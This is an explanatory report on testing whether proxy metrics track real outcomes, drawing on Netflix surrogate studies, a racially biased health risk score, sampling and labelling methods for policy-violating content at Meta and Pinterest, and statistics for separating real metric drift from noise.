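*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tested a new proxy, a weighted sum of several metrics, before adopting it. Researchers took 123 past A/B tests of the kind they meant to use it for, mostly of changes such as improvements to recommendations. They estimated how much the company's main long-term metric would have gained overall under several possible launch rules, including ones that used the new proxy or the existing one. The new proxy did better than the existing one, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests.

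### Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Many effects take months to appear, but most A/B tests last two weeks or less, so operators use short-run measures as surrogates for long-run outcomes. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of a long-run outcome from one or more of these measures. The operator fits a model to data from users whose long-run outcomes are already known, applies it to both groups in a new test, and estimates the long-run effect as the difference between the groups' average predictions.

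An *autosurrogate* is a simpler version that uses only the short-run effect on the metric of interest, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, a platform might use a change's effect on daily users in the first week to estimate its effect on daily users six months later.

The standard justification for a surrogate index assumes that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures in the model. This assumption goes back to criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989 for clinical trials. If the change also affects the outcome in some other way, the estimate can be wrong, and in the worst case it has the wrong sign, which is called the *surrogate paradox*.

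Suppose each extra visit in a user's first week leads to 0.5 extra visits per week half a year later, because people form a habit. A batch of pushy notifications adds 0.2 visits in the first week, so the surrogate predicts 0.1 extra visits per week later. But the notifications also annoy some users, who silence the app, and this reduces later visits by 0.3 per week. The net long-run effect is a loss of 0.2 visits per week, even though the notifications raised early visits and early visits cause later ones.

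### How often the direction reverses

Sigerson and colleagues discussed this risk at a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Their main example was a change to a ranking algorithm, where staff have seven days of engagement data and want to know the effect on daily users after six months. Most participants did not consider reversals of sign a common problem, and thought that published work overstates how common they are because a reversal is more interesting than a result that holds up. They agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to improve on.

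The published evidence mostly supports using short-run effects as a proxy for long-run effects. Google has found that the two usually have the same direction. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

The most detailed figures come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 past tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in total. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each change's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. If Netflix had launched every change with a significant positive effect, decisions based on the predictions would have matched decisions based on the measured effects about 95% of the time.

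The 95% agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because most changes aren't worth launching by either measure. The two-week predictions identified 65% of the changes that the two-month data supported launching, and 79% of their picks were correct. Together, these figures imply that for every 1,000 changes, Netflix would launch about 96 using the two-month data and about 79 using the two-week predictions, with 62 in common. Never launching anything would therefore have matched the two-month data about 90% of the time. However, the two-week predictions never favoured a change that the two-month data showed to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that running 53% more tests would make up for the missed launches, and that shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let Netflix run up to four times as many.

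This is good evidence against assuming that every proxy fails once people act on it. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year and routinely make decisions from short-run results. If those results were often in the opposite direction from the long-run ones, the people who run long experiments should have noticed.

The Netflix study used the same metric at two weeks and two months, and the first 14 days counted towards the 63-day average. It tests whether early values of a metric predict its later values, not whether the metric tracks viewers' satisfaction. A metric could pass this test even if users considered it a poor measure of what they want.

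An effect can also change a lot in size without changing sign. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. On social media, a ranking change can take around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it will have reached only about 15% of that size after a week.

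The workshop's participants also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams tend to stop a test early if the results look very bad, so platforms have few long-run measurements of such changes. A surrogate that worked in past tests may also stop working when a team starts optimizing for it. One participant gave the example of a platform where engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then no longer reliably predict engagement at 60 days.

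### When it does reverse

Participants said reversals are more common in three areas: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and certain pricing tests. Most public examples concern quality or relevance.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality terms in ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
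| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered within three months and rose relative to a holdout |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

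In the first example, Facebook took a random group of users and removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that push down low-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics, but after two years it was less active than other users. A team that relied on a one-month test would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity and might have removed them for everyone.

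Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't give the size of the later decline. Facebook may also have changed its ranking in other ways during those two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in many long experiments the company keeps updating the version under test, so the result reflects the later changes as well as the original one.

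The YouTube experiment, described earlier, points the same way. In both experiments, protecting quality reduced engagement at first and increased it later.

An operator can therefore rely on short-run metrics for many ordinary changes but needs more evidence when a change affects the quality of what people see. Long holdouts provide that evidence, but slowly. Human judgements could give an earlier warning, since a reviewer can recognise clickbait in the first week of a test, long before users start to leave.

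### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can also work well on average but fail for a particular group of people. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for scoring how reliable an existing proxy is, searches for such groups. A well-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

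*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

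The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, mainly by counting each patient's active chronic illnesses. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy at any given score.

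When the researchers compared costs instead of health, they found almost no difference. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The tool therefore predicted cost, as it was trained to, about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicting cost more accurately meant underestimating Black patients' needs more. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference in cost, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

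To estimate how much this affected enrolment, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also tested the effect of changing the *label*, the outcome that a model learns to predict. They trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile.

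| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients with far more than their share of costs and illnesses, and the models differed by less than five percentage points on every outcome. But the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Someone who compared only the models' overall accuracy could easily have missed this.

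Doctors' involvement did not fix the problem. They saw background information on patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. By the study's own test, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses within each level would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Human review of individual decisions is therefore not a substitute for testing a system's proxy, especially if reviewers mostly see cases the system has already ranked highly.

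The number of chronic illnesses is an imperfect measure of need. An illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap could be even larger. The study also relies on the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. But the cost label was a poor proxy from the start rather than one that had drifted, and the hospital already had the records to discover this.

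### What has happened since

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results came from existing data, and the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a later version of the tool.

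In 2019, New York's regulators told Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company behind the tool, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The study's funder, NIHCM, reported that the researchers offered other health care organisations free help with removing bias from their algorithms.

By 2021, the team behind the playbook had worked with dozens of organisations and replicated the original finding in other settings. They reported that bias came far more often from models aimed at the wrong outcome than from models that aimed at the right outcome but predicted it badly for some groups. They had seen similar problems outside medicine, such as using income as a proxy for creditworthiness and arrests as a proxy for criminality. Because the team was looking for such cases, its impressions don't show what share of all deployed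 models have the problem.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine which risk factors a model should use when its label is biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test AEquity, a method that compares possible labels before anyone trains a full model. With a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, AEquity could identify which of the three labels in the table would lead to the least bias. The sample was only 3% of the available data, so a hospital might be able to run a similar check before it commits to a label.

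## Drawing the sample and collecting human judgements

Checking a proxy requires a steady supply of human judgements for comparison. Users provide some of these unprompted when they report a post, press a thumbs-down button or write to complain. This feedback helps an operator find individual problems, but it can't show on its own whether a proxy has drifted, because users choose whether to respond and the operator doesn't know how those who do differ from the rest.

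### The trouble with volunteered feedback

Suppose a feed serves 10,000 views, 60% of them to satisfied viewers. If 2% of satisfied viewers press thumbs-up and 1% of dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the platform collects 120 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, or 75% positive. Later, only half the viewers are satisfied, but a redesign has moved the thumbs-down button into a menu and halved its use. The platform then collects 100 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down, so the positive share rises to 80% even though satisfaction has fallen by ten percentage points.

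Reports of harmful content have similar problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures such content. Users don't report many harms, sometimes because they were looking for the forbidden content. The rarest violations produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

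Reporting may also seem pointless to users. Arturo Béjar, a former consultant to Instagram's well-being team, found that 51% of users said they had had a bad or harmful experience on the app in the previous week. According to Michigan Public (2023), he also found that only 2% of those who reported harmful posts got them taken down. Some harms don't break any rule. Ortutay quotes a note in which Béjar described the comment "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. It upset her deeply, but he considered it far from a policy violation. A count of violations would not have included it, even with a carefully drawn sample.

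### A random sample of what users saw

The simplest remedy is to draw views at random and have someone judge each one. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), the company samples views instead of posts on Facebook and Instagram because a post that breaks the rules may get a million views or none, and Meta wants to know how much of this content people saw. The sample covers the parts of the two services that account for over 90% of views but leaves out private messages.

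A sample of views can't reveal wrongful removals, because nobody can view a post after the company takes it down. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a separate sample of posts the company has acted against, in which reviewers look for enforcement mistakes.

A sample of views also gives heavy users more influence, since someone who watches 200 videos a day is 20 times as likely to appear in it as someone who watches 10. That is appropriate for measuring what the feed shows. To measure how people feel about the service, the operator should sample users instead, and decide who counts as a user. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) points out that a survey of one month's active users over-represents the most active people among everyone who visits over six months.

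With 5,000 random views, an operator can estimate a satisfaction rate of 70% to within about 1.3 percentage points either way. Rare events are harder to measure. If 0.1% of views break a rule, the same sample contains about five violations, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.03% to 0.23%, so prevalence could double without the operator noticing. If reviewers find no violations in 7,500 views, they can conclude only that prevalence is probably below 0.04%.

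Meta publishes upper limits of this kind for its rarest violations. For some other violations, it uses *stratified sampling*, which draws more views from places where violations are more likely. For example, if people saw more violations in groups than in the main feed, Meta would sample more views from groups.

### Sampling rare violations at Pinterest

Pinterest goes further and gives every post its own chance of selection. For a given day, let C be the number of views a post received, and let Y be 1 if the post breaks a particular rule and 0 if it doesn't. Prevalence is the sum of C × Y over all posts, divided by the sum of C. The models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules also give each post a risk score, s. The post's sampling weight is

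C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. Posts without a score get a typical score, such as the day's median. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. A post's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts.

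This fills the sample with risky posts, so the share of violations in it is far too high. To correct for this, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) ÷ sum of (C / p)

Both sums run over the sampled posts. For example, suppose a site has only four posts and 1,000 views in a day, and ignore ε.

| Post | Views (C) | Risk score (s) | Weight | Chance per draw (p) | Breaks the rule? | C / p |
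|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.10 | 60 | 40% | No | 1,500 |
| B | 300 | 0.10 | 30 | 20% | No | 1,500 |
| C | 60 | 0.50 | 30 | 20% | No | 300 |
| D | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 20% | Yes | 200 |

The true prevalence is 40 views out of 1,000, or 4%. Suppose the operator makes ten draws, putting each post back afterwards, and gets A four times and each of the others twice. Two of the ten draws, or 20%, are of D, which breaks the rule. But the values of C / p for the ten draws add up to 10,000, and D contributes 400 of this, so the estimate is 4%. Other samples of ten would give estimates above or below 4%.

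Now suppose that rule-breakers change their methods and the outdated model gives all four posts a score of 0.1. The chances of selection become 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, and C / p becomes 1,000 for every post. The estimate is then the share of draws that land on D, which is still 4% on average. The formula uses each post's actual chance of selection, so it works even if the scores are bad. But the estimate is less precise, because the operator can expect to pick D 4 times in 100 draws instead of 20. The standard error doubles from about 1 percentage point to 2.

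Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 300,000 posts and 10,000 draws per estimate. As they made the risk score less informative, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The confidence interval widened by 27% when the score deteriorated moderately and by 63% when it deteriorated severely.

Pinterest also compared the method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily use. With the same number of labels, the method's samples had 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share of violations found by views alone in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but if 0.1% of views were of content that broke a rule, 10,000 labels would include 60 to 114 violations instead of 10.

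An operator can weight the sample too heavily toward high-risk posts. In the simulation, raising the exponent on the risk score from 1 to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because some posts had such small chances of selection that a few of them dominated each estimate.

The same method can supply the extra top-scoring videos that an audit of a feed needs if it uses predicted watch time instead of the risk score.

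### Users, raters and experts

| Judge | Best placed to judge | Cost and speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own interest, satisfaction or distress | Cheap and immediate, but each question interrupts someone | Most don't answer, and they often can't check facts |
| Paid raters | Whether an item fits written guidelines | Days to weeks for a large batch | Misreading guidelines, missing rare violations, mistaking length for quality |
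| Experts | Factual accuracy and difficult cases | The most expensive, and few are available | Overlooking what ordinary users find confusing |
| Language models | Clear rules that apply to very many items | Under a day, at the lowest cost per label | Repeating the same mistake across the whole sample |

These judges notice different things in the same output. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for a chatbot's answers in their fields. They also asked ten lay users, who had used such professionals' services, and five language models. For advice on breakfast cereals, one dietitian set limits, such as less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the amount of fibre. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient and all the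 nutrition facts. Lay users generally cared more about layout, cost and plain language, while the models' criteria mostly restated the request.

The experts spent about 25 minutes on each scenario, which had only three answers to review. A platform can't have experts review thousands of items a month at that pace, so it has to save them for questions that others can't answer.

Raters without expert knowledge may judge by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers often confused the criteria, and at least one rewarded apparent effort and length over accuracy.

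People's thresholds also depend on how common their target is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to sort images of white blood cells into normal cells and blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. During each block of images, the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after every image whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell as blast cells became rarer, though the effect was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, their reluctance increased little or not at all. Novices who received feedback first remained reluctant throughout the next 120 images, half of which were blast cells.

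*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 62 outcomes, found that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence. But the opposite can happen when people have neither feedback nor a clear standard. In earlier experiments that Lyu and colleagues describe, people called more neutral faces threatening once threatening faces became rare.

When a platform removes more harmful content, its raters see fewer violations. They may then miss more of what remains, which exaggerates the improvement, or apply a broader definition of harm, which hides it. Keeping the share of likely violations in the raters' queue roughly constant should reduce both effects, and oversampling risky posts makes this easier.

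### Wording the question and weighting the answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions on Facebook's short-video feed. Viewers answer a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The question is easy to answer, but it doesn't measure whether the video was worth the viewer's time. Operators should keep the same wording and scale from month to month, whichever question they choose.

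Even a random survey becomes unrepresentative if some people are more likely to answer than others. The error from *nonresponse* grows with the share of people who don't answer and with how much their opinions differ from those of the people who do. In the survey behind *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, response rates rose with ratings, so a simple average would overstate satisfaction.

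Suppose a platform surveys 400 heavy users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 600 light users, 50% of whom are satisfied. Overall, 62% of these users are satisfied. If 20% of the heavy users and 5% of the light users answer, the platform gets 80 answers from heavy users, 64 of them satisfied, and 30 from light users, 15 of them satisfied. The unweighted satisfaction rate is 79 out of 110, or 72%. To correct it, the platform can weight each answer by 1 divided by the group's response rate, so that a heavy user's answer counts 5 times and a light user's 20 times. This gives 620 out of 1,000, or 62%.

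The arithmetic is the same as Pinterest's, but Pinterest knows each post's chance of selection exactly because it sets that chance itself. A survey operator has to estimate each user's chance of answering. In the example, the correction works only because the light users who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. If dissatisfied light users were less likely to answer than satisfied ones, the weighted figure would still be too high.

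Platforms can estimate these chances from many characteristics besides how often someone visits. *USM* (2024) uses a model of who submits a survey to correct the responses on a video platform. A similar correction in *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017), based on readers' browsing logs, changed the results only slightly. Either the people who answered were fairly typical, or they differed in ways the logs didn't record. An operator should track the response rate alongside the answers, because a sudden change in who responds can look like a change in satisfaction.

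### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers make mistakes, so operators often collect more than one label per item. Meta may have two people review a sampled post and, if they disagree, ask a third to decide. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Using the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts with an average of about 2.2 reviews per item.

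Double labelling also shows how consistently reviewers apply the guidelines, but the raw rate of agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 posts. Each flags 50 as violations, and they both flag the same 30. They also both pass 930, so they agree on 96% of posts. But two reviewers who flagged 5% of posts at random would agree 90.5% of the time, since 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

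κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 96% of posts, and chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each reviewer had flagged half of the posts and they had still agreed on 96%, kappa would have been 0.92. An operator therefore shouldn't compare the kappa of a random sample with that of a sample containing many more violations.

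*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) treats a low kappa as a sign that the guidelines are ambiguous or that training has failed. A high kappa shows that reviewers are consistent, but they may all be making the same mistake. For example, if a rule bans nudity except in medical images, but the training course leaves out the exception, every reviewer would flag photographs of mastectomy scars. Kappa would be high, and adding reviewers would only add more wrong verdicts. The operator can find the mistake by comparing the verdicts with experts' labels, and can then retrain the reviewers on the exception.

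Pinterest keeps a gold set for this purpose. Its experts label the items and settle disagreements, and the company records which version of the policy each label follows. When adding items, it looks for posts unlike those already in the set. Its gold set for adult content balances violations and acceptable posts, unlike the mix users see. That balance is useful for testing labellers, but the share of violations in a gold set can't be used to estimate their prevalence on the site.

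### Language models as labellers

In its published examples, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and language models now do most of the labelling. The model receives a post's images and text, along with an expert-reviewed description of the policy. It returns a verdict, a brief reason and its confidence. Pinterest uses these verdicts only for measurement, and the labelling model is separate from the enforcement models that supply the risk scores. If one model did both jobs, any kind of violation it failed to recognise would escape both enforcement and measurement.

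People still decide the correct label. Before Pinterest uses a model to measure a policy area, the model's labels must be close enough to the majority decision of three people. Afterwards, reviewers check a random part of each day's sample. The company also tests the model on the newest items in the gold set to see whether it can label new kinds of content correctly. It 
retests the same model and instructions on an older, fixed version of the gold set, where any change in the results points to a technical fault.

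Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with a single trained, non-expert reviewer. The table gives the differences in percentage points for two policy areas. *Recall* is the share of violations that a labeller catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags. *F1* combines recall with precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations.

| Labeller | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | F1, area A | F1, area B |
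|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

The majority vote of three reviewers did better than a single reviewer on every measure. Gemini matched or slightly beat the single reviewer on F1, but in area A it wrongly flagged more acceptable posts. The other two models flagged posts less readily there and missed more violations. The majority vote of the three models came close to the single reviewer in both areas. Newer versions of all three models have since come out, so the gaps may have changed.

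Overall accuracy on a gold set can hide a high false positive rate. In earlier tests by Tian and colleagues, one version of GPT-5 was 0.9 points more accurate than a single reviewer, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. The extra violations it caught offset the false alarms in the accuracy score because the gold set was balanced between violations and acceptable posts. In live traffic, acceptable posts vastly outnumber violations. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean that about half of all measured violations were false positives, so operators may need to correct their estimates for labelling errors.

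Pinterest's own figures show large savings. Tian and colleagues report that replacing three-person majorities with language models cut costs more than thirtyfold and turnaround time tenfold. Dobi and colleagues report that costs fell more than tenfold and time about fifteenfold compared with human-only review. The cost estimates may differ because of their baselines, since three reviews cost about three times as much as one. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly and can now measure it daily. Its reviewers also see less harmful material.

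People are still needed even when more models are used to check the first one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that chains of models judging other models can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. If they all score fluent answers above accurate ones, each additional judge can strengthen that bias. The same problem arises when reviewers agree on a wrong reading of the guidelines, and the remedy is again a gold set from human experts.

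### Standards that change during the work

Experts' labels can change too, because people often work out what they want by looking at examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) named this *criteria drift*. Its nine participants had experience building products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. They graded some of the model's outputs as they worked.

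Participants changed their standards by adding criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output and by reinterpreting the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

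Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. They all wanted the model to avoid hashtags, but one thought it should ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have stabilised with more time. Participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model with new faults could prompt further changes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from nine volunteers in sessions of about an hour, and none of them was monitoring a deployed system.

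Later work by Szymanski and colleagues also found that criteria changed after people read the outputs. The criteria from experts, lay users and models became more alike because they all focused on features the outputs happened to contain. Someone who writes criteria only after reading flawed outputs may not think to ask for something that every output left out. Experts often wrote their most demanding criteria before seeing any outputs, so it makes sense to collect criteria both before and after people read them.

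The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. Some recent tools try to make revising the criteria more systematic. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) derives scoring rules from examples, and *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria in the differences between solutions to the same task.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether people give the same item the same score twice. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then repeated the exercise, typically about three weeks later. The human-written idea was the same both times, which the participants didn't know in advance. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to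 1.01.

Despite the paper's title, this average change could easily be due to chance. It is much clearer that individual scores are unreliable, since one researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The relative weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

The repeated idea also helped the team detect a false improvement. Between the two rounds, they tuned a language model to the first round's ratings and used it to select new ideas for the second. The new selection appeared better, but the gain disappeared once the team accounted for the change in how participants rated the repeated idea.

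Operators can borrow this technique by letting reviewers revise the criteria during a pilot, then writing the criteria down and keeping them fixed. Each later batch can include some unmarked items from the first one, so that a change in the average verdict on those items reveals a change in the reviewers. If the policy has to change, experts can relabel the existing gold set under the new version, as they do at Pinterest. This shows how many verdicts the new wording reverses before anyone applies it to live traffic.

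## Telling real divergence from noise, a changed world or a changed judge

A fall in human judgements can mean that a proxy has drifted, but it can also come from chance or from a change in what people post, what they want, or the judges themselves. To tell these apart, the operator should track the trends in the proxy and in human judgements, as well as the average judgement at each level of the proxy. The last is the most direct evidence of metric drift, because a fall means that the same proxy score now corresponds to less of the target.

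### Twelve weeks on an invented platform

Suppose a video platform launches a new ranking model (the figures are invented). Over twelve weeks, watch time rises 6%, from 2.00 to 2.12 minutes per view. Before the launch and again at the end, the platform asks random viewers whether a video was worth their time, and collects 4,000 answers each time. The share who say yes falls from 62% to 58%.

The standard error of the difference between two shares is

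√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which here is 1.1 percentage points. The fall is therefore about 3.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 3,000 tries. With only 400 answers each time, the same fall would be about 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

The platform can also split the answers by how long people watched.

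| Length of view | Average minutes | Share of views, before | Share of views, after | "Worth your time", before | "Worth your time", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 30% | 24% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 2 | 40% | 40% | 62% | 61% |
| Long | 3 | 30% | 36% | 74% | 60% |

If views of each length had stayed as worthwhile as before, the shift towards long views would have raised the overall figure to 63.4%. The actual figure is 5.4 points lower, so the overall fall of 4 points understates the problem. Nearly all of the loss is among long views, which used to be the most worthwhile and are now no better than medium ones.

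The platform also kept a holdout group on the old ranker, and at the end 61.5% of 4,000 answers from that group were yes. Both groups answered the same question over the same twelve weeks, so a change in season or in how people read the survey should affect them about equally. The holdout's fall of 0.5 points could easily be chance. The best estimate is that the new ranker caused the other 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 5.6. This estimate may be too low if uploaders have started to pad their videos to suit the new ranker, because the holdout group sees those videos too.

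Pinterest keeps a similar table for a different purpose. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divides posts into buckets by a model's score and uses its daily labelled sample to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to a given category. It then estimates the category's prevalence in any experimental group from that group's mix of buckets, without new labels. In 92% of about 300 audits, the estimate's 95% interval contained the figure from direct labelling.

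The method assumes that each score bucket has the same prevalence in every group, which is less safe when an experiment acts on the score. One test removed posts that scored 0.70 or more for a category. Prevalence fell by 27.0% according to the bucket-based estimate, but by 19.4% according to direct labelling. For a second category, the figures were 36.0% and 23.5%. Chance could explain some of the gap. The replacement posts may also have included more posts that the model scores too low.

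### How small a change the sample can reveal

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that a test would probably detect, with the probability usually set at 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% probability. In the example, it is about 3.1 points with 4,000 answers each time and about 9.7 points with 400. Detecting a change of one point would take about 38,000 answers each time. An operator should calculate the minimum detectable effect before collecting data, because "no significant change" means little if the sample was too small to detect anything but a large change.

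Daily estimates are noisy, so Pinterest averages them over seven days. Dobi and colleagues show that if daily errors are independent, comparing one week with another can reveal a relative change as small as about 0.76 times the daily relative margin of error. With a 10% daily margin, for example, the company could detect a 7.6% change. In three policy areas, it can typically detect changes as small as 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5%, using 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day respectively. The area with the fewest labels has the smallest detectable change because prevalence and the quality of the risk scores also matter.

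Pinterest alerts an on-call employee when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable effect. This threshold is strict enough that, if the normal approximation holds, random variation alone would trigger an alert in only about 0.5% of comparisons. However, a true shift of exactly that size would trigger an alert only half the time.

Errors on neighbouring days are often correlated, which makes a weekly average less precise than it looks. If the correlation is 0.5 between errors one day apart, 0.25 between errors two days apart, and so on, the standard error of a weekly average is 56% larger than the simple formula gives. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat their formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. They also find that in many policy areas, day-to-day movement comes less from sampling than from labelling decisions and changes in topics, which collecting more labels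 doesn't fix.

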